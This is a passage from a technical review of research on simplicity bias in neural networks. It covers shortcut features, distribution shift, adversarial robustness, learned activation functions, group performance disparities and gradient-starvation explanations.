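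Other researchers have reproduced the MNIST-CIFAR result. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a four-layer network and then swapped the digits between the classes while keeping the labels. The error rose to nearly 100%, whereas swapping the photographs did not change it. Muon, an optimiser that gives weaker features a larger share of each update, did not help the network use the photographs. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) reports 97.44% accuracy when only the digit half is informative and 51.92% when only the photograph half is.

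### From neglected features to failures

Randomising the simplest feature is a correlation shift because it removes the feature's relation to the label. Under this shift, the networks in the table would fall from perfect accuracy in distribution to chance-level accuracy.

The network's confidence would not reveal the failure. If a zero appears above a truck instead of a car, the two halves of the image indicate different classes, but the logits hardly change. Shah and colleagues conclude that methods that detect distribution shift from a network's outputs may therefore fail.

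Shah and colleagues link the same behaviour to adversarial perturbations. On LMS-5, a boundary that depends on one feature has a small margin, so a small change to that feature is enough to flip the answer. They tested this with universal adversarial perturbations, each a fixed change that causes errors when added to many different inputs. The simplest feature received 99.6% of the perturbation on LMS-5, 99.9% on MS-(5,7) and 99.3% on MNIST-CIFAR. On the synthetic data, fully connected networks, convolutional networks and GRUs were vulnerable to essentially the same perturbation. This fits the known fact that perturbations designed for one network often work on another, since networks that all use the same simple feature would share a weakness.

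### Two remedies that failed

An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. It helps most when its members make different mistakes, as they plausibly do if they rely on different features. Shah and colleagues first tried ensembles on MS-5, where every feature is a 5-slab. With a deliberately small training set, single networks reached about 75% accuracy. Because no feature was simpler than the others, random starting weights led different networks to different slabs. Ensembles of five networks improved accuracy by about 15%, and ensembles of ten by about 20%.

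They then used data with one noisy linear feature, which can give at most 75% accuracy, and many 7-slab features that predict the label perfectly. Every network relied on the linear feature and got the same examples wrong. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%. Based on this result, they suggest that ensembles help in practice by combining several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture, without learning complex ones such as shape. They did not test this on natural images.

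Adversarial training, which trains a network on examples perturbed to cause errors, should in principle push the network towards a larger margin. Shah and colleagues tested this on data with ten 5-slabs with narrow gaps and ten 7-slabs with wide gaps. A classifier that used only the 5-slabs could withstand perturbations of size up to about 0.30, while one that used all 20 features could withstand about 0.62.

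Networks with layers of 1,000 units learned to resist perturbations of up to 0.25 by combining several 5-slabs, but still ignored the 7-slabs. At 0.30 and above, where resistance would have required the 7-slabs, training collapsed and accuracy fell to 50%. Doubling the width did not help. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to optimisation problems, so the experiment does not show which slabs a successfully trained network would have used against these larger perturbations.

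On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training worked much better as a defence, raising accuracy under attack from about 0% to between 98% and 99% with a perturbation limit of 0.3 per pixel. Shah and colleagues say that the networks still ignored the photographs and so fell short of the best possible robustness, but these figures leave little room for improvement at that limit. The column headed "CIFAR10-randomized" in their table is probably mislabelled and shows accuracy with the digits randomised. Accuracies in it are near 50%, which would mean that the networks depended on the photographs if the heading were right. But the ordinary networks also score about 50% there, and randomising the photographs did not lower their accuracy in the other tests.

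### The argument and its weakest premise

The case against simplicity bias under distribution shift can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Real data contain several features that predict the label, and some are simpler than others.
2. When several features predict the label, standard training produces a network that relies on the simplest and ignores the rest.
3. In real data, the spurious features are simpler than the core features.
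4. In the test data, the spurious features' relation to the label weakens, vanishes or reverses.
5. Therefore, the network's accuracy falls on the test data, even though it was high on held-out data from the training distribution.

The conclusion follows if all four premises hold for the same task. The first is easy to accept. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling white swans from bears, where colour separates the two except when the bear is a polar bear, and shape almost always separates them. The fourth is about a particular test set, and we can check it by measuring how often the feature and label agree in that set.

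The theorem and the experiments support the second premise, but only for constructed data, and in most of the experiments the simplest feature always agrees with the label. Kirichenko and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained ResNet-20 networks on stacked images in which the digit agreed with the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training examples, while the lower half always agreed with it. They measured accuracy on the combination of digit and lower half where the networks did worst. At 100% agreement, the networks scored 0%, as the 2020 results would predict. At 99% and 95%, they learned the core feature, the lower half, well. So a small share of training examples in which the digit disagrees with the label can be enough to prevent a network from ignoring the core feature completely, at least in these networks. The 95% version of the data is still in use, for example in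 *The Rich and the Simple* (2025).

This matters for natural data, where a spurious feature rarely predicts the label perfectly. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds used the birds as well as the backgrounds. A weaker version of the second premise can still support the conclusion, but the expected fall in accuracy is smaller. In the 2020 experiment with a noisy linear feature, covered in the next section, networks relied exclusively on that feature even though it did not match the label perfectly, so the size of the minority group cannot be the whole explanation.

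A network can also encode a feature internally without using it for its answer. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal outputs of their networks, using examples in which the two halves were unrelated. For images with one digit stacked on another, the classifier recovered the core feature with 99% accuracy even when the network had been trained at 100% agreement, compared with 92% when the network had been trained on the upper digits alone. For MNIST-CIFAR at 100% agreement, accuracy was comparable to the 61.4% from a network that had seen only digits. Randomised accuracy cannot show whether a network encodes a feature it doesn't use, because it tests only what affects the output.

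The 2020 paper gives no direct evidence for the third premise. Shah and colleagues introduce it with the words "we hypothesize that spurious features are simple". They could not test it with any of their data sets, because they chose which feature would be simple and which would change at test. If the core feature were the simpler one, the same bias would protect the network against the shift.

The reviewers of Shah and colleagues' draft focused on this gap between constructed and natural data. One argued that one can always construct a data set on which a given bias fails, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. This is a good objection to any general claim that simplicity bias is harmful. It is weaker against the second premise, because the theorems do not imply that ordinary networks will completely ignore features they can easily learn.

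The area chair added that Shah and colleagues had no evidence of harm on natural images, where it isn't clear whether a "feature" is a pixel, a patch or the output of a filter. Two of the original authors later acknowledged in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) that earlier work relied on partly synthetic data because there was no general and rigorous definition of features.

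The area chair also asked for more cautious wording, and the published abstract says only that extreme simplicity bias "could" explain the effect of seemingly benign shifts. But the body of the paper still says that the phenomenon "can be easily explained" this way, even though the next sentence introduces the third premise as a hypothesis.

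## Can simplicity bias hurt even without a shift?

In the experiments covered so far, relying on the simplest feature did not reduce accuracy until the data changed, because that feature predicted the label at least as well as the others. Shah and colleagues also built data in which the simplest feature is less predictive than the rest. They tested the networks on the training distribution, so a shift could not explain any loss of accuracy.

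### A simple feature that is sometimes wrong

The data set has one noisy linear feature and 49 seven-slab features. In 90% of examples, the linear feature separates the classes as before. In the other 10%, its value is a random number between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever the label. A cut at zero classifies half of these correctly by chance, so the linear feature alone predicts the label 95% of the time. Each slab feature predicts the label perfectly.

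Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks, each with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units, on 40,000 examples. For each network, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on held-out data. These networks scored 94.0% to 94.9% on test data. Accuracy fell to 50% when the team randomised the linear feature, so the networks had learned nothing useful from the slabs. But networks of the same sizes reached about 100% when the training data contained only slabs, with settings that were among the 180.

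Training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. Of the 40,000 training examples, about 4,000 are ambiguous, and a cut at zero misclassifies about 2,000 of them. A network with 99.9% training accuracy makes only 40 mistakes, so it has fitted nearly all of those 2,000 examples. If it had learned a slab, it would also have classified the ambiguous test examples correctly. Since it did not, it must have memorised the training examples one by one.

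The networks could not have memorised the ambiguous examples from the linear feature alone. If we sort the 4,000 examples by that feature, their labels switch about 2,000 times. A network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units that uses a single feature can switch its answer at most 201 times, yet the network of that size made only about 80 training mistakes. It must therefore have used the slab coordinates to tell individual examples apart, even though it did not use the pattern in the slabs. So the networks can't be strictly invariant to the slab features on the training examples, although Shah and colleagues describe them as invariant.

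This failure doesn't fit every definition of simplicity. The linear rule predicts 4,000 of the training labels no better than chance, and recording those labels takes about 4,000 bits. A slab rule needs six cuts instead of one, which adds perhaps 50 bits if each cut takes 10, but it leaves no labels to record. A learner seeking the shortest description of the training labels would have chosen a slab. Such a learner should switch to better features as the data grow, but these networks did not switch even with 40,000 examples. They were biased toward a simple feature, but the function they learned, a linear rule plus a long list of exceptions, was not simple.

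Stronger weight decay would not have solved the problem. It stopped the networks from memorising the exceptions, but they still did not learn the slabs, so training and test accuracy both stayed at 95%, even after 10 million updates. Shah and colleagues left it out of the search for this reason.

Kirichenko and colleagues got a different result with stacked images, where networks learned the core feature well when the digit matched the label in 95% of training examples. The type of error may explain part of the difference. A digit that doesn't match the label clearly indicates the wrong class, whereas the noisy linear feature is wrong only for examples very close to the cut. The networks and the complex features also differed, so neither experiment shows how noisy a simple feature must be in general before a network stops relying on it. Shah and colleagues claim only that simplicity bias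 can hurt in the iid setting, and add that their search does not rule out a fix within SGD.

### Learning a different preference

A synthetic data set can show that this kind of harm is possible, but not whether it occurs in real tasks. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for real tasks on which a network does better with a weaker preference for simple functions. They varied this preference by changing the activation function, the fixed function that each unit applies to its input. The earlier paper *Neural Redshift* had found that ReLU activations are a major cause of simplicity bias in common networks.

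They describe an activation function by its values at about 50 evenly spaced points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines. These values can form almost any shape, including waves and sudden jumps. The method then learns the values in two nested loops:

1. Start with a flat activation function, or with a ReLU.
2. Give a network random weights, and split the training data at random into a part for training and a part for validation.
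3. Train the weights on the first part while keeping the activation function fixed.
4. Measure the error on the validation part, and adjust the 50 values slightly to reduce it.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new random weights and a new split, training for longer each time, until validation performance gets worse.

Researchers call this meta-learning because the outer loop learns something that improves the inner loop's learning. Each round uses new weights and splits so that the function doesn't depend on any particular ones. Afterwards, Teney and colleagues freeze the activation function and train a new network with it in the usual way.

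They measure the complexity of a trained network by its total variation. They draw a straight line between two training inputs, follow the network's output f along it, and add up every rise and fall:

TV = average over pairs (x₁, x₂) of ∫ |f′(x)| dx, taken along the line from x₁ to x₂.

An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, while one that goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and then to 1 again has a total variation of 3. Total variation closely tracks a frequency-based measure. It can't be used to compare data sets, because the distances between inputs differ from one data set to another. As defined, it also doubles if a network doubles all its outputs, so a more confident classifier can look more complex.

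### Where ReLU is good enough, and where it is not

The learned activation functions gave almost no advantage on ordinary image classification. Teney and colleagues tested them on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and found small gains only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. When the search started from a ReLU, it arrived at something very close to GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is already widely used. Starting from a flat function instead produced functions shaped like short bursts of waves, which did about as well. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers settled on ReLU-like functions by trial and error, largely on image tasks like these.

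They then used the same images for a regression task, in which the network outputs a single number. The classes 0 to 9 became evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, and the class whose value was nearest the network's output counted as its answer. The table gives the accuracy of networks with four hidden layers.

| Images | ReLU | Activation learned on the same data | Activation learned on all four data sets |
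|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% | 76.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9% | 75.1% | 72.8% |
| SVHN | 42.9% | 54.1% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% | 17.4% |

On MNIST, accuracy rose with total variation in the regression task but not in classification, which supports the idea that regression needs more complex functions. But the regression task is artificial. In CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the class order is arbitrary, so the network has to fit jumps that come from the numbering rather than the images.

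Activation functions learned on one data set could also hurt performance on another. The one learned on CIFAR-10 cut MNIST accuracy from 76.7% to 57.6%, so greater complexity is not an advantage in itself.

A further test in the supplement to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* raises doubts about the source of the gains. On Fashion-MNIST regression with one hidden layer, accuracy was 53.1% with ReLU, 57.2% with a learned activation, and 56.7% with an activation learned only to reduce training error. Most of the gain may therefore come from making the training data easier to fit, which matters more for small networks than for large ones.

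Tabular data is a more practical test, because boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules, often beat neural networks on it. Teney and colleagues suspected that simplicity bias was the cause, since a small change in a column such as the day of the week can change the answer abruptly. On 16 real classification data sets, ReLU networks were generally less accurate than trees. A learned activation function closed the gap, and so did a tanh function with one adjustable number that controls its steepness, so the result probably does not depend on the elaborate search used to learn the activation function.

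The best networks had a separate learned function for each column of the table, and they sometimes beat the trees. Their outputs changed sharply at particular values of single columns, as a tree's do. Because these networks also had a new way to treat columns separately, the whole gain is harder to attribute to complexity. The best level of complexity varied between tables. On data about credit-card defaults, low complexity worked best and ReLU networks did quite well. The networks' gains on other tables are compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' finding that the labels in most tables are compressible, because a table can have a regular pattern that a ReLU network is slow to fit.

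Modular arithmetic is the clearest example. In addition modulo 27, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 27, so 20 + 10 gives 3. Researchers train a network on some pairs of numbers and test it on the rest. ReLU networks often fit the training pairs long before they do well on the test pairs, a delay called grokking. A network with one hidden layer and a learned activation reached high test accuracy about ten times faster, with almost no delay.

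The learned function looked like a sine wave whose frequency depended on the modulus, which makes sense because remainders repeat at regular intervals. The rule for modular addition is short, but its output keeps rising and falling, so it is simple by description length but complex by frequency. The sine-like function made this rule easier for the network to find. The result is therefore evidence against preferring slowly varying functions, but not against preferring short descriptions.

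The benefit extended across 22 such tasks. Teney and colleagues scored each activation function by its speed or accuracy relative to the best result on each task. ReLU averaged 19.9%, functions learned for a single task averaged 54.0%, and one learned on all the tasks together averaged 61.5%. However, some networks with learned activations lost test accuracy during long training, while ReLU networks that had learned the rule did not.

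The last experiment again uses images made of two tiles, an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, now with all ten classes of each. Both tiles predict the label in training, but only the digit does in one test set and only the photograph in the other. The ReLU network relied on the digits, and its accuracy was at chance, 10%, when only the photograph was informative. Teney and colleagues then learned one activation function for each tile, using validation images in which only that tile predicted the label. Each function made the network rely more on the tile it was optimised for. Shah and colleagues had seen no such effect when they replaced ReLU with three other standard activations, so it seems to need a function chosen for the purpose.

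Unlike the other tests, this one involves a correlation shift, and the method needs validation data that indicate which feature to prefer. Even with such data, the method's network was less accurate on the photographs than a ReLU network trained where only the photographs were informative. If trained long enough, the method's network also gradually went back to relying mainly on the simple features. The effect was less clear when SVHN images replaced the photographs.

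All these networks were small: those for the combined images had a single layer of 32 units, and Teney and colleagues ran every experiment on one laptop. They did not try the method on large models, because it requires retraining a network each time the activation function is adjusted. They also chose tasks on which they expected ReLU to do badly, so the results do not show how common such tasks are. They optimised the activation functions for accuracy and measured complexity only afterwards. On SVHN regression, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activations differed in accuracy even at the same total variation, so something other than complexity must also have changed. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this, but still consider simplicity bias very effective on average.

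### Unequal accuracy in balanced data

Average accuracy can also hide harm that falls mostly on one group of examples. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2023) asked whether a network trained on an easy and a hard group together does worse on the hard one than we would expect from training on each group alone. They gave the groups equal numbers of examples, and in their main experiments no label was more common in one group than in the other. So neither a shortage of examples nor a spurious correlation between group and label could explain a gap in accuracy.

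They first train a separate network on each group and call the difference in test accuracy the estimated disparity. They then train one network on both groups and call the difference the observed disparity. The amplification factor is

k = observed disparity / estimated disparity.

If separate networks score 95% and 85%, the estimated disparity is 10 points. A joint network that scores 94% and 82% has an observed disparity of 12 points, so k is 1.2.

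Bell and Sagun ran a controlled test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs sorted into broad categories. A standard network, ResNet-18, easily separates flowers from aquatic mammals but has more trouble separating medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Bell and Sagun merged the two problems into one, with flowers and medium-sized mammals in one class and aquatic mammals and carnivores in the other. The network eventually fitted every training example from both problems, but it learned the easy one much faster. On test data, the accuracy gap between the two problems was larger than expected from training on each separately, mainly because accuracy on the hard problem was lower. They found similar results on Fashion-MNIST and on a set of handwritten letters.

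Across 30 such combinations, the amplification factor was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller and older network. Switching to LeNet was not a good way to avoid the problem, because its overall accuracy was poor. In ResNet-18, the factor peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1. It also fell almost to 1 as the network became wider. Stopping training early can therefore make the gap worse, while using a wider network may remove most of the amplification.

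Bell and Sagun also tested the effect on photographs of people and homes. On FairFace, which contains face photographs labelled by perceived race and age, they trained ResNet-18 to predict age using racial groups of equal size with matching age distributions. It was least accurate on faces labelled as black. The gap between this group and the others was larger than estimated in all but one comparison, but gaps measured from the white-labelled group were smaller than estimated. On Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects from around the world, the gap between the poorest quarter of households and the other quarters was also mostly larger than estimated. That test is weaker because the mix of objects differed between income groups and the features came from a pretrained network.

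These results show that accuracy can differ between groups even when the data are balanced, but they are weaker evidence that simplicity bias causes the difference. Bell and Sagun call a group simple if the network classifies it accurately, and do not measure the complexity of the functions the network learns. They expected stronger weight decay to increase the amplification by favouring simpler functions, but it had almost no effect. They also tried a penalty that steers the network towards a chosen level of sensitivity to its inputs. This brought the amplification factor below 1 at every level they tried, including those meant to favour simpler functions. If simplicity bias caused the amplification, strengthening the bias should have increased it.

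### Is the harm only a second-order effect?

In a 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues replied to Shah and colleagues by separating two questions about generalisation. The first-order question is why networks with far more weights than training examples generalise at all. The statistician Leo Breiman posed this question in 1995, asking why such networks do not overfit. The second-order question is how to improve a network that already generalises reasonably well, for instance by changing its architecture or tuning its training. Mingard and colleagues accept that networks may be too strongly biased towards simplicity, but describe Shah and colleagues' arguments as "mainly about 2nd order effects".

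For the noisy linear feature, this reply is convincing. A learner that picked at random among all functions that fit the training labels would score about 50% on new examples. The networks scored about 95%, and a perfect learner would score 100%. Their preference for the linear feature therefore left them 5 points below the perfect learner, but they were still 45 points above the random one. They also memorised up to about 2,000 exceptions while staying within one point of the best accuracy that the linear feature allows. The first-order question is about this ability to fit a lot of noise with little loss of accuracy. The preprint's own example of a second-order effect is the choice between small and large batches in training, which changes accuracy by up to 5%, about as much as the 5 points lost here.

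But a second-order effect can still be important. Mingard and colleagues themselves say that differences of 5% can matter enormously in practice. In their reply, they defend simplicity bias as an explanation of why networks generalise, but leave open whether a different preference would work better on a given task. In Teney and colleagues' results on tabular data, a different preference often does work better.

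The distinction is harder to maintain for the tasks on which ReLU does worst, because those results concern the first-order question of whether a network generalises at all. In CIFAR-10 regression, where chance accuracy is about 10%, the learned activation doubled the network's lead over chance, from 6.1 to 12.6 points. In modular arithmetic, some ReLU networks fitted the training pairs, but their test accuracy stayed near zero.

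The theory behind the reply can accommodate such failures. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments on yes-or-no functions, networks did well only when their built-in preference suited the target. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, also warns, citing Shah and colleagues, that too strong a preference for simplicity makes complex functions hard to find. Its experiments only weakened the preference, so they could not test this claim. The results on modular arithmetic suggest that the ordinary ReLU preference is already too strong for some targets, at least when we measure simplicity by how slowly a function varies.

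## Why does a network take the simple feature and neglect the other?

The course of training better explains why the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments neglected the slab features than a lack of capacity does. The networks had enough capacity, since they learned the slabs easily when nothing simpler was present. But the first gradient step moves a network much more strongly towards a linear feature than towards a slab. Once the network can classify most examples confidently with the linear feature, little error is left to drive the learning of anything else.

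### The first gradient step

Take a network with p hidden ReLU units and small random weights,

f(x) = (1/p) Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x).

The label y is −1 or 1. The loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), the two-class form of cross-entropy, which is the usual loss for classification. The first update follows from this loss in three steps.

1. Because the weights are small, f(x) is close to zero for every example. The derivative of the loss with respect to f(x) is therefore about −y/2, and every example pulls on the weights equally hard.
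2. A ReLU unit passes on a gradient only for inputs that activate it, which are those with wⱼ · x > 0. Gradient descent therefore changes unit j's weight on coordinate i in proportion to aⱼ times the average of y xᵢ, counting only the examples that activate the unit.
3. When there are many coordinates, any single one has little influence on whether a random unit is active. The active examples are then close to a random half of the data.

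The update along coordinate i is thus roughly proportional to aⱼ · E[y xᵢ], where E stands for the average over all training examples.

| Feature | How it relates to the label | E[y xᵢ] |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | xᵢ = y | 1 |
| Noisy linear | xᵢ = y, except in a share λ of examples, where xᵢ = −y | 1 − 2λ |
| 3-slab | xᵢ = 0 if y = −1; xᵢ is −1 or 1 equally often if y = 1 | 0 |
| XOR | y = −x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are −1 or 1 at random | 0 for both inputs |

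On the slab, the positive examples at −1 and 1 cancel out. For the XOR, neither input alone carries any information about the label.

The updates for the slab and the XOR are not exactly zero, because each coordinate slightly affects which units are active. With d coordinates, this adds a term of about 0.4/√d for each XOR input, compared with (1 − 2λ)/2 for the noisy linear feature. If d is 100 and λ is 0.1, these are 0.04 and 0.4, so the linear feature's initial update is ten times as large. In Theorem 1 of Shah and colleagues, the same cancellation keeps the slab weight near its starting value.

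This derivation separates linear features from the rest, but it does not rank the others. The average is also zero for a 5-slab and a 7-slab whose intervals lie symmetrically around zero, so the networks' preference for the 5-slab must arise later in training.

### When the simple feature succeeds

Under cross-entropy loss, each example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), where m = y f(x) is the example's margin in the network's output. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when m is near 0, and falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. The gradient for a complex feature is averaged over the same examples, so it shrinks as the simple feature raises their margins, even though the network has not yet learned the complex feature.

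*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for a version of this effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data, and z₂ the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

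dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0,

meaning that strengthening one feature weakens the network's final response to the other. They proved that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of two weakly coupled features. The proof uses a linear approximation of a very wide network, with two classes and cross-entropy loss.

Pezeshki and colleagues' simplest experiment has two classes of points in a plane, arranged as interlocking half-moons. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

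A penalty on the size of the network's outputs did work. Pezeshki and colleagues call this method spectral decoupling. It stops the margins from growing, so the examples keep contributing to the gradient. They also tested it on Colored MNIST, where the colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 75% maximum for a classifier that uses only the digits, given the noisy labels. But training accuracy fell from 91.1% to 70.0%. Even an ideal learner would rely on colour, because it is the more predictive feature in this training set, so the result is weaker evidence about starvation than the half-moons result. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned the penalty using the test distribution.

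Gradient starvation can be useful when test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that if the dominant feature is just as predictive at test time, neglecting the weaker features protects the network from overfitting to them.

### A proof for XOR with a linear shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed this process from random weights to test accuracy in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input has d coordinates, all −1 or 1. The label is the XOR from the table above, y = −x₁x₂. The third coordinate is a spurious feature that matches the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples, and the remaining coordinates are random. SGD trains both layers of the network and draws a fresh batch at every step, so the network gains nothing by memorising examples.

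With step size η, training goes through three phases:

1. For about √(log d / d)/η steps, the units sort themselves out. By the end, each unit's weight on x₃ has the same sign as its output weight, so the unit supports the class that x₃ indicates.
2. For about log log d / η steps, the weights on x₃ grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar rate, but they lack the head start from the first gradient. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on almost every input is simply x₃.
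3. For the rest of training, the margins on the majority group are large. The weights on x₃ keep growing, but more slowly. The growth of the XOR weights now shrinks exponentially as the majority margin rises.

By the theorem, after about log(d)/η steps, or slightly fewer if the starting weights are larger, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, where C is a constant. This holds with probability at least 1 − d^(−C). As d grows, the two accuracies tend to 1 and 0. By then, the number of examples the network has seen is roughly d times a power of log d. Margalit Glasgow had earlier proved that this many are enough for such a network to learn the XOR when there is no spurious feature, so the network fails here because of the spurious feature and not because it has too little data.

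The theorem requires a correlation so strong that the minority share λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, and so vanishes as d grows. A data set with a fixed minority of 5%, like Waterbirds, does not meet this condition. The first two phases do not require it, so the shortcut takes the lead even when λ is constant. The condition guarantees that the lead lasts through the third phase.

The reason is a balance between the two groups. Majority examples push the weight on x₃ up, and minority examples push it down. The majority is larger, but each of its examples pulls less as its margin m grows, while the minority examples pull harder. The forces are equal when

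m = log((1 − λ)/λ).

Beyond that point, the weight on x₃ shrinks and the network may learn the XOR. In simulations with 100 coordinates and ten hidden units, the XOR stayed suppressed at λ = 0.1. With a large enough λ, several units learned it after about 500 steps, while others still encoded the shortcut, which the network never fully unlearned. Networks with 50 units and a large λ eventually classified both groups perfectly.

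LaBonte and Muthukumar also calculated when the XOR overtakes the shortcut in an idealised network with one unit. If s is the size of the XOR weight once the shortcut has reached its balance, the time is

τ = log(√m / s) / (2λ(1 − λ)m),

with m as above and time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size. For s = 0.001, the formula gives:

| Minority share λ | Margin at balance | Time until the XOR overtakes |
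|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 571 |

In this model, a small minority delays the learning of the core feature but does not prevent it. LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for constant λ preliminary, and there is still no proof for a full network. The result agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments on stacked images, where a small minority was enough for networks to learn the core feature. Shah and colleagues' networks never switched away from the noisy linear feature, but they had memorised the exceptions in a fixed training set. Once a network has memorised an exception, that exception no longer affects the weight updates. Training on fresh batches prevents this memorisation.

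### Why cross-entropy can favour a shortcut plus memorised exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the loss can favour this combination. They used a linear model with 300 input coordinates. One is a core feature equal to the label. Another is a shortcut that agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and is ten times as large as the core feature. The other 298 are noise.

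The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, including the minority examples, with a loss of about 10^(−9). But its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label in only 10% of examples, and about 30% on new minority examples.

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the model's weights after it has fit the data. Their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Relying on the shortcut keeps the weights small, since a weight of 0.1 on it contributes as much margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The shortcut gets the minority examples wrong, but there are only about 100 of them, and the model can identify each one by its noise coordinates. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution depends more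 on the shortcut than on the core feature if the minority is small, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough. The result holds even for models with fewer weights than training examples.

Both features here are linear, so counting linear pieces does not distinguish them. Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and does not explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later.

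Their account is compatible with Shah and colleagues' observation that networks end up with a needlessly small margin, because the two concern different margins. Shah and colleagues measured the distance from an input to the decision boundary, while cross-entropy favours a large output margin relative to the size of the weights. In a network with hidden layers, one margin can be large while the other is small. Morwani and colleagues proved this for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. If one coordinate separates the classes linearly, the maximum-margin solution uses only that coordinate, no matter how many others separate them non-linearly. The proof assumes that the coordinates are independent given the label, that training converges, and that the classes are at least 2 apart on the linear coordinate.

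If large margins cause the problem, a loss that discourages them should help. Puli and colleagues tried four such losses, including spectral decoupling. On Waterbirds, the losses raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. This supports their account. But spectral decoupling also worked on their linear data, where an assumption behind Pezeshki and colleagues' theory of gradient starvation does not hold, so its success does not show whether large margins or gradient starvation was responsible.

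### Predictivity against availability

In Puli and colleagues' data, the network took the shortcut because that feature's size made it more available. Hermann and colleagues studied availability separately from predictivity, and they point out that Pezeshki and colleagues' "strength" mixes the two.

They generated data from two numbers, a core feature that predicts the label with 90% accuracy and a shortcut that predicts it no better. Each number sets the length of an arrow in its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and the input is the sum of the two arrows. Lengthening the shortcut's arrow by a constant factor makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts the label. They trained each network on 3,200 examples and tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers. They then scored, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much more the network relied on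 the shortcut than the best possible classifier does.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one, the shortcut. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive, for example when it was 85% accurate and amplified to 64 times the size. Deeper networks had a larger bias towards the shortcut. Linear networks had relatively little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it.

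The same happened with images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where ResNet-18 relied more on the shape that covered more pixels, even when its colour was less predictive. This could help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does. On images from Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much faster than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they enlarged the birds, removed patches of background or took out the background's colour.

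Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes a very wide network's output on another. They proved that in a linear network, availability doesn't affect how sensitive the output is to each feature. In a ReLU network, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, which rises with predictivity. By this formula, the output is more sensitive to an 85% predictive feature than to a 90% predictive one once the first is amplified about 1.24 times as much as the second. The proof relies on an approximate kernel and tightly clustered classes, so the exact threshold may not apply to real networks.

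Puli and colleagues' linear model was strongly biased, which seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues' result. The difference is probably due to the noise coordinates in Puli and colleagues' inputs, which a linear model can use to memorise the exceptions to the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues' linear model could not do this because their inputs vary only along the two feature directions.

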